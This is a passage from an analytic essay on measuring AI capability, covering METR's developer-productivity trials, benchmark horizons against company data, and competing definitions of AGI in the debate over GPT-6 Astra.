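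The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in machine learning had predicted savings of 38%, and those in economics had predicted 39%.

With so few developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The conditions were also hard for AI, because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, had strict quality standards, and were already very familiar to the developers. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not mean that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the Cursor editor, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because many claims about newer models rest on the same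 kind of impression.

In August 2025, METR began trying to update the result with a larger group and newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR (2026) considered the data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that developers held back some tasks and ran several agents at once. Running several agents at once makes it unclear how much time to count toward each task.

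METR still thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The refusals show that many developers would not willingly give up the tools, though the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

### More code and more research

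Counting output avoids having to find people willing to work without AI, but the result depends on what is counted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity had risen far more than releases of finished software. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get it to users, and faster coding does not speed up those steps by the same amount.

The same uncertainty affects a figure from Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research. Under each model, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before and that the code is no wordier. Becker and colleagues had avoided measuring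 output by the amount of code because AI can make code longer without making it do more.

Laboratory biology tests chatbots outside software, on work that requires skilled hands as well as good advice. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory procedures either with chatbots and the internet or with the internet alone. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the whole sequence of core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference well within chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual procedures, so there may be a modest benefit that the trial missed because so few people finished in either group. The chatbots dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may guide beginners better. The chatbots' high scores on written biology questions were not enough to predict what novices could do in the laboratory with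 their help.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with records of work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published charts of how often agents succeed at their researchers' own tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Naam finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

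He then estimates what METR's test would show, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates are roughly six hours, which is 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's.

Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled but new to the project, and Naam notes that an insider could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the benchmark overstates the length of tasks AI can complete by a factor of only about 4 at Google and 3 at OpenAI. With horizons doubling every four months, AI's performance on real research would then lag the benchmark by seven or eight months, which is too short a delay to ease concerns about rapid progress.

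Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, no fixed correction will make the two measures agree.

Progress looks faster on OpenAI's longer tasks. On tasks lasting four to eight hours, agents succeeded 13% of the time in March and 35% in October. The October rate was higher than their 23% success rate in March on tasks half as long.

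Both findings can be true because agents' success rate at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 46% at two to four hours to 35% at four to eight. Extended to shorter tasks, that trend reaches 80% only at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write the software that runs finished models. If a quarter of requests were of a kind that agents could never handle, their overall success rate would stay below 80% even on one-minute tasks. A researcher who delegated only the monitoring would still find them very useful.

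So Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do across the whole range of research work. His 80% figure is less informative about any one kind of work, and five months at one company is a short record for projecting a widening gap.

### Task choice, revenue and adoption

The choice of tasks affects both of Naam's measures. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies specifically train their models to do. Solving one or two more tasks could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

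The success rate in the company data depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It will understate progress if they hand over harder work as agents improve, but overstate progress if they stop delegating tasks that agents never complete. OpenAI's September figures also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

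The leading companies' sales grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected, which seems to contradict Naam. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict, but more useful only as fast as doubters predict. Epoch AI considers revenue a possible counterexample. High revenue does show that customers find something worth paying for, but it is compatible with short horizons, because a company can earn a great deal from enough 15-minute tasks. Some customers may also be paying for experiments they will later abandon.

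Another reply is that adoption takes time. The political commentator Richard Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the absence of rapid growth and mass job losses more puzzling. Slow adoption could explain much of that absence, but it explains Naam's data poorly, because OpenAI's researchers have the best agents available and use them constantly. By October they were running 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day.

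### Missing ability or slow uptake

A model may not have changed some kind of work because it can't do the work or because people haven't started using it. One can find out by giving it a real task, with the information and tools a person would have, and seeing whether it succeeds reliably. A better model may be needed if it fails, but if it succeeds and hardly anyone uses it, the obstacle is cost, habit, rules or ignorance. In Epoch AI's email example, the model can write the message but lacks the information it needs, so neither a better model nor a more willing user would be enough until someone reorganizes the work.

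People's own explanations for not using AI are of limited help. In a 2025 survey cited by Epoch AI, 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said it was not helpful, required or used in their job, while only 14% said they did not understand how to use it and 12% that they did not trust it. People who have never tried a tool are badly placed to judge it, so these answers are weak evidence that AI lacks the ability to help them. Even people interested in AI can misjudge it. When Carlini invited people to predict which tasks GPT-4 could do, the typical participant did worse than someone who gave every task a 50% chance.

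A small example of an advance that people did take up comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that would not run. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at this troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. Questions in a main internal support channel also declined, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took them over. These declines don't show whether researchers now solve their problems faster or better, but many no longer need a colleague's help.

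## From capable systems to claims of general intelligence

A machine can take over part of a job without being generally intelligent, as the pocket calculator did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means competence across most or all human cognitive tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI's president said he believed his company had built it. Whether he was right depends on how AGI is defined, and on whether a machine's success at tasks that require intelligence in people is evidence that the machine has the same intelligence.

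### What each definition counts as evidence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to do the work without someone directing every step. The best evidence would be records of AI systems doing whole jobs better than the people who hold them. But the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Measuring by wages, hours or occupations could give different answers, and physical work is a large part of all three. The definition also depends on what the economy pays for. If AI made software almost free, programming would be a smaller share of valuable work, and the same programming system would be further from AGI.

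In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed placing AI systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of asking whether they are generally intelligent. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. They rated ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", or about as capable as an unskilled person. To place a system on the grid, researchers must compare it with people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The team did not specify which tasks to use, and a model could be expert at most tasks on one list but few on another.

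François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Much simplified, what a system shows on one task is proportional to

difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty depends on how much the task differs from anything the system has seen before. Suppose two players reach the same skill level at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000, and each player's built-in knowledge counts as another 10 hours. They are equally skilled, but the first scores about 50 times as high on this measure. A good exam result is therefore weak evidence if the system trained on similar exams. Applying the definition properly requires new tasks and a record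 of everything the system has already seen, and AI companies rarely publish such records.

Hendrycks, who led the teams behind MATH and MMLU, and a large group of co-authors, including Bengio, proposed a profile in 2025. They define AGI as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4 out of 10 to 10, and the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories. A total can obscure this gap, since a system with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90%. The team compares such a system to a person with amnesia.

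### The step from performance to intelligence

Claims that a machine is intelligent often take this form:

1. The system does X as well as a person.
2. In people, doing X indicates general intelligence.
3. So the system has general intelligence.

*Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here's why* presents Carpenter's 2023 argument that nobody can be good at language without being intelligent, because language is about the world. He concluded that whatever ChatGPT was doing must be "a form of general intelligence". He thought its main deficiency was long-term memory.

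Hofstadter had made a similar inference about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and not just a chess player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Strong chess may well be a sign of broader ability in a person, but the abilities Deep Blue used to play did not help it do anything else. Inferring general intelligence from a machine's success at a task therefore requires the further premise that the success depends on comparably general abilities.

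In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the right outputs do not guarantee intelligence. A big enough table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any test conducted by keyboard, he says, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could not exist, because GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant to his claim, and the claim is correct. But his argument does not show how likely it is that a real network, which has to produce its answers from far less storage, is intelligent.

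He also denies that judging people and machines differently is biased. A shopper can usually identify fruit in a grocery store with a quick look, but not if she knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text is likewise a reason to demand more evidence. That seems reasonable, though a system's origin matters mainly as a clue to how it works. The tracing experiments on Claude provide some direct evidence of how it works, so they should count for more than its origin in the cases they cover.

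### Do models' scores share a general factor?

Among people, the inference from one ability to others has statistical support. Those who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do better than average at arithmetic and spatial puzzles. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to all of them. With all quantities on a standard scale, the simplest version is

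score on test i = λᵢ × g + eᵢ

where λᵢ, the loading, measures how strongly test i depends on *g*, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews three studies that looked for similar patterns in language models.

| Study | Models | Average correlation between tests | Main finding |
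|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 0.56 | Three factors: language modeling, reasoning, comprehension |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 0.73 | One factor on every test, accounting for 66% of the variation |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | Not given | One component accounts for about 80% of the variation |

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as people do. Kearns argues that this is largely because some models are bigger. Similarly, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill are correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because all three increase with age. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

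Statisticians can estimate how much of a correlation would remain among models of the same size. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other, and of a and b with size, then what remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose the correlation between two tests, r, is 0.56, and each test correlates with size at 0.70. After controlling for size, the correlation between the tests is only 0.14. If each test instead correlates with size at 0.50, the remaining correlation is 0.41, so the conclusion depends heavily on how closely the scores follow size.

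The evidence is mixed on whether a single general ability explains language models' scores across benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count explained only a quarter of the variation in their general factor. The rest could reflect a general ability, or differences in training data and methods that improve many scores at once. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, and those abilities affect the scores. On data from one public leaderboard, it fit better than an ordinary factor model and did not need a dominant factor. It also predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than Ruan's method.

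Language models are also an unusual population to study statistically. Companies may release only the models that test well, and the field changes too quickly for stable patterns to form. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded about 85% of them because of redundancy, which psychologists don't have to deal with in human volunteers.

A general factor is still useful for prediction. Ruan's team used the scores of weaker models to forecast how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. But the factor describes how models differ from each other, not which abilities each one has. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no effect on the factor. Every model in a set could therefore lack long-term memory, and their scores could still show a strong general factor.

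Models' abilities also don't necessarily divide up the way people's do. Ilić and Gignac first tried to sort the tests into the categories of the theory that Hendrycks's team later used, but could not get an acceptable fit. The ten-part profile is still a sensible checklist of what educated adults can do, but a model's "reading and writing" score may not reflect a separate ability in the model.

### The case that AGI is already here

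Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, and Peter Norvig argued in October 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later computer has surpassed it. Earlier AI systems did only the task they were trained for, while a chatbot could handle many subjects, languages and kinds of task, and could follow instructions for tasks its developers had never considered. On this view, a system can be general and still make many mistakes. The argument is consistent, and close to what Morris and colleagues meant by "emerging" AGI, but it sets a much lower standard than the other definitions.

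Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. Belkin is the theorist who told Aaronson that he had not seen the boom in AI coming. For general intelligence, they require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, they do not require perfection, mastery of everything or superhuman ability, because no individual person meets those standards. Johnson says they also do not require a humanlike design, because the brain is just one way to build a mind.

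They arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. A separate team found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the humans. The middle tier includes winning Olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it. They conclude that the best models have passed the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

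Their appeal to consistency is the most persuasive part, because each common objection would also exclude someone whose intelligence nobody doubts. People have false memories, so making things up can't rule out intelligence. Nor can communicating only through language, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Slow learning doesn't count against the resulting ability either, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who needed a single year. They compare systems that do nothing until asked to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions.

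Several readers of Daily Nous found these replies too hasty. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and set his own goals. Daniel Story noticed that the comment first defines AGI as doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but later calls it anthropocentric to require some of them. The chess example also misses Chollet's point. The two masters are equal at chess, but the one who took a year will probably learn the next game faster.

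The replies are also weak because they deal with one deficiency at a time. Each comparison is to a person, or an imagined oracle, that lacks one thing and has nearly everything else. Someone who could not form lasting memories, never set a goal and could not tell knowledge from guesswork would be a much less obvious example of general intelligence. Whether today's models lack all of these is a factual question that the comparisons don't settle.

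### The case that it isn't

Gary Marcus and his colleagues Quattrociocchi and Capraro wrote a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, whereas general intelligence means coping with new environments and changing goals.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the human evaluators but used systematically different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often withheld judgment or lowered their confidence, while the models tended to answer confidently. Agreement on the verdicts was therefore a misleading guide to how the models would handle doubtful cases.

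Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and reports that few firms see meaningful returns. The estimate is a forecast, and low returns could come from slow adoption. They also wrote that models' solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined known techniques. OpenAI has since reported that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best bound of 240. Mathematicians would have to examine the proof to judge whether it needed a new idea, because a better bound alone doesn't show this.

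Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has focused on what a high score means. One problem is leaked questions. Rewording is another, since a student who answers a question correctly can usually answer a reworded version, while a model may not. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. A system can also rely on clues unrelated to the skill. One image classifier seemed to recognize skin cancer, but it had learned that photographs of malignant growths were more likely to include a ruler. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* objects to a headline in *Nature* on similar grounds, because the claim that AI had beaten humans was based on particular benchmarks. These problems are reasons to test more carefully, but they don't show that a model which passes careful tests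 lacks the ability.

Yann LeCun compares machines with ordinary people instead of experts. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replies that there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of data. He adds that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

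This applies Chollet's measure to driving. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, which is fair, since experience before driving lessons also counts. Another pointed out that driverless taxis already carry paying customers. LeCun's examples are still good evidence against claims that a system can do everything people can, but not against claims that use a definition limited to non-physical tasks, such as that of Morris and colleagues.

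Some people who expect AGI soon still see gaps in current models. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. He had said in April that models still needed to learn continuously from experience, remember better and reason more consistently, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

### Objections to the question itself

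The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and has immediate consequences, but nothing in particular happens on the day a system meets some definition of AGI. AGI's economic effects depend on how businesses adopt it, which could take decades. Companies and governments therefore can't work out their plans or precautions from an announcement that AGI has arrived.

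*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, also objects more to the question than to the answer. It points out that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they were the same thing.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is generally intelligent is little help in planning. For most decisions, it is better to ask whether the system can reliably do a particular kind of work. But breadth still matters, because a broadly capable system is more likely to succeed at jobs nobody has tested it on. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the Hendrycks profile and the Morris grid can show how broad a system's abilities are.

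### Moving goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts by asking for a harder test of intelligence whenever a machine passes one. Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 column first published by Vox, describes this pattern. Over six years of reporting, the columnist kept hearing that language models would never manage some simple task because it required "true intelligence", and within months or years they managed it. Experts once said the same of programming.

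Someone who predicted that no language model would ever write a program was wrong and ought to say so, as Carlini did. A claim such as "anything that can write a program is generally intelligent" is instead a standard of evidence, and people can learn that a standard was bad. Deep Blue was a good reason to abandon Hofstadter's belief about chess, which was a bad standard. The accusation is fair when someone quietly replaces a failed prediction with a new one and remains just as confident.

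Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that enthusiasts have lowered the standard for general intelligence. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Later definitions replaced this with benchmark scores or economic output. In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues also reject economic definitions, because they think profit may result from intelligence but isn't part of it. Both groups therefore agree that OpenAI's charter describes something other than general intelligence.

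Anyone can avoid both accusations by stating beforehand what a result would prove. ARC Prize did so when it launched ARC-AGI-3, saying that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet has also said he would concede when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This standard requires new tests as machines pass the old ones, but repeated failures to design such tasks would satisfy it.

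### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra calls it the world's most intelligent model but does not call it AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at a press briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He thought people might later date AGI's arrival to this model.

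According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman was asked whether his claim that AGI had arrived was a formal declaration. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, also announced that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

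The published evidence falls well short of the standard for general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most paid work. Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, and scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office work. Both results were better than those of OpenAI's previous model, but neither shows that Astra meets the charter's standard.

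ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on most ARC-AGI-3 levels, which is good evidence of efficient learning within those games. But moves in a game are only a small part of a system's experience. Chollet's measure also counts experience from training, and Astra's training run used more than 100,000 specialized chips. The games also cover a narrow range of skills.

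ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The foundation also expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games in its Standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%, and not only with software that preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

Supporters can reply that people remember their own reasoning too, so a test that removes that memory is unfair. In that case, the candidate for AGI is the model together with its software. But TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an older model, cleared every level using software that Nvidia built. If the near-perfect score was a reason to call Astra AGI, there was a similar reason to call Opus 5 with Nvidia's software AGI.

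Memory is a problem for Astra on the Hendrycks profile. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work, which helps it finish long projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they can hide a model's inability to learn from experience and retain what it learns.

The Morris grid describes Astra better, since Astra's test results would put it at a high level on many tasks. But TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of banking support and scientific programming, so its gains were uneven.

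It is hard to find a definition under which Astra marks the arrival of AGI. AGI had already arrived by 2023 under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard. Seven months before Astra's launch, Chen and colleagues also thought it had arrived. The published evidence is not enough to show that Astra meets the stricter definitions.

### A ladder of claims

Arguments about AGI often go straight from a test score to a conclusion about general intelligence. The table lists the claims in between, using mathematics as an example.

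| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model got 98% on a very hard mathematics test | A published setup, and a result that outsiders can repeat |
| Ability | It can do advanced mathematics | Success on new and reworded problems, and on other mathematics tests |
| Practical use | It helps mathematicians get more done | Comparisons of work with and without it, including time spent checking |
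| Generality | It can do most of what an educated adult can | Results on a list of abilities chosen beforehand, including unfamiliar tasks |
| Understanding | It grasps what its proofs mean | Evidence of how it reaches its answers, and an agreed meaning of "understanding" |

Even a test score can be uncertain. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. The model's stated hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back shortly after publication. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups.

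Kearns explains two checks from psychology that researchers can use to judge whether a score reflects an ability. Scores on different mathematics tests should agree with one another, and they should agree more closely than they do with scores on, say, geography tests. If a model's mathematics scores track its geography scores just as closely, the tests may only be measuring how good the model is at benchmarks.

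A narrow tool can transform a job, while a general system may not be useful if it is too expensive or makes too many errors for the work in question. To support a claim of generality, researchers have to test the abilities a model is likely to lack, such as remembering last week's work, and report each result separately, because an average can hide a score of zero.

More tests of the same kind will not establish understanding. Concept-swapping experiments like those on Claude are relevant if understanding means using the right concepts to reach an answer. Anyone who agrees with Bender and Koller that words get their meaning from contact with the world would also want to know what connects the model's words to the things they name.
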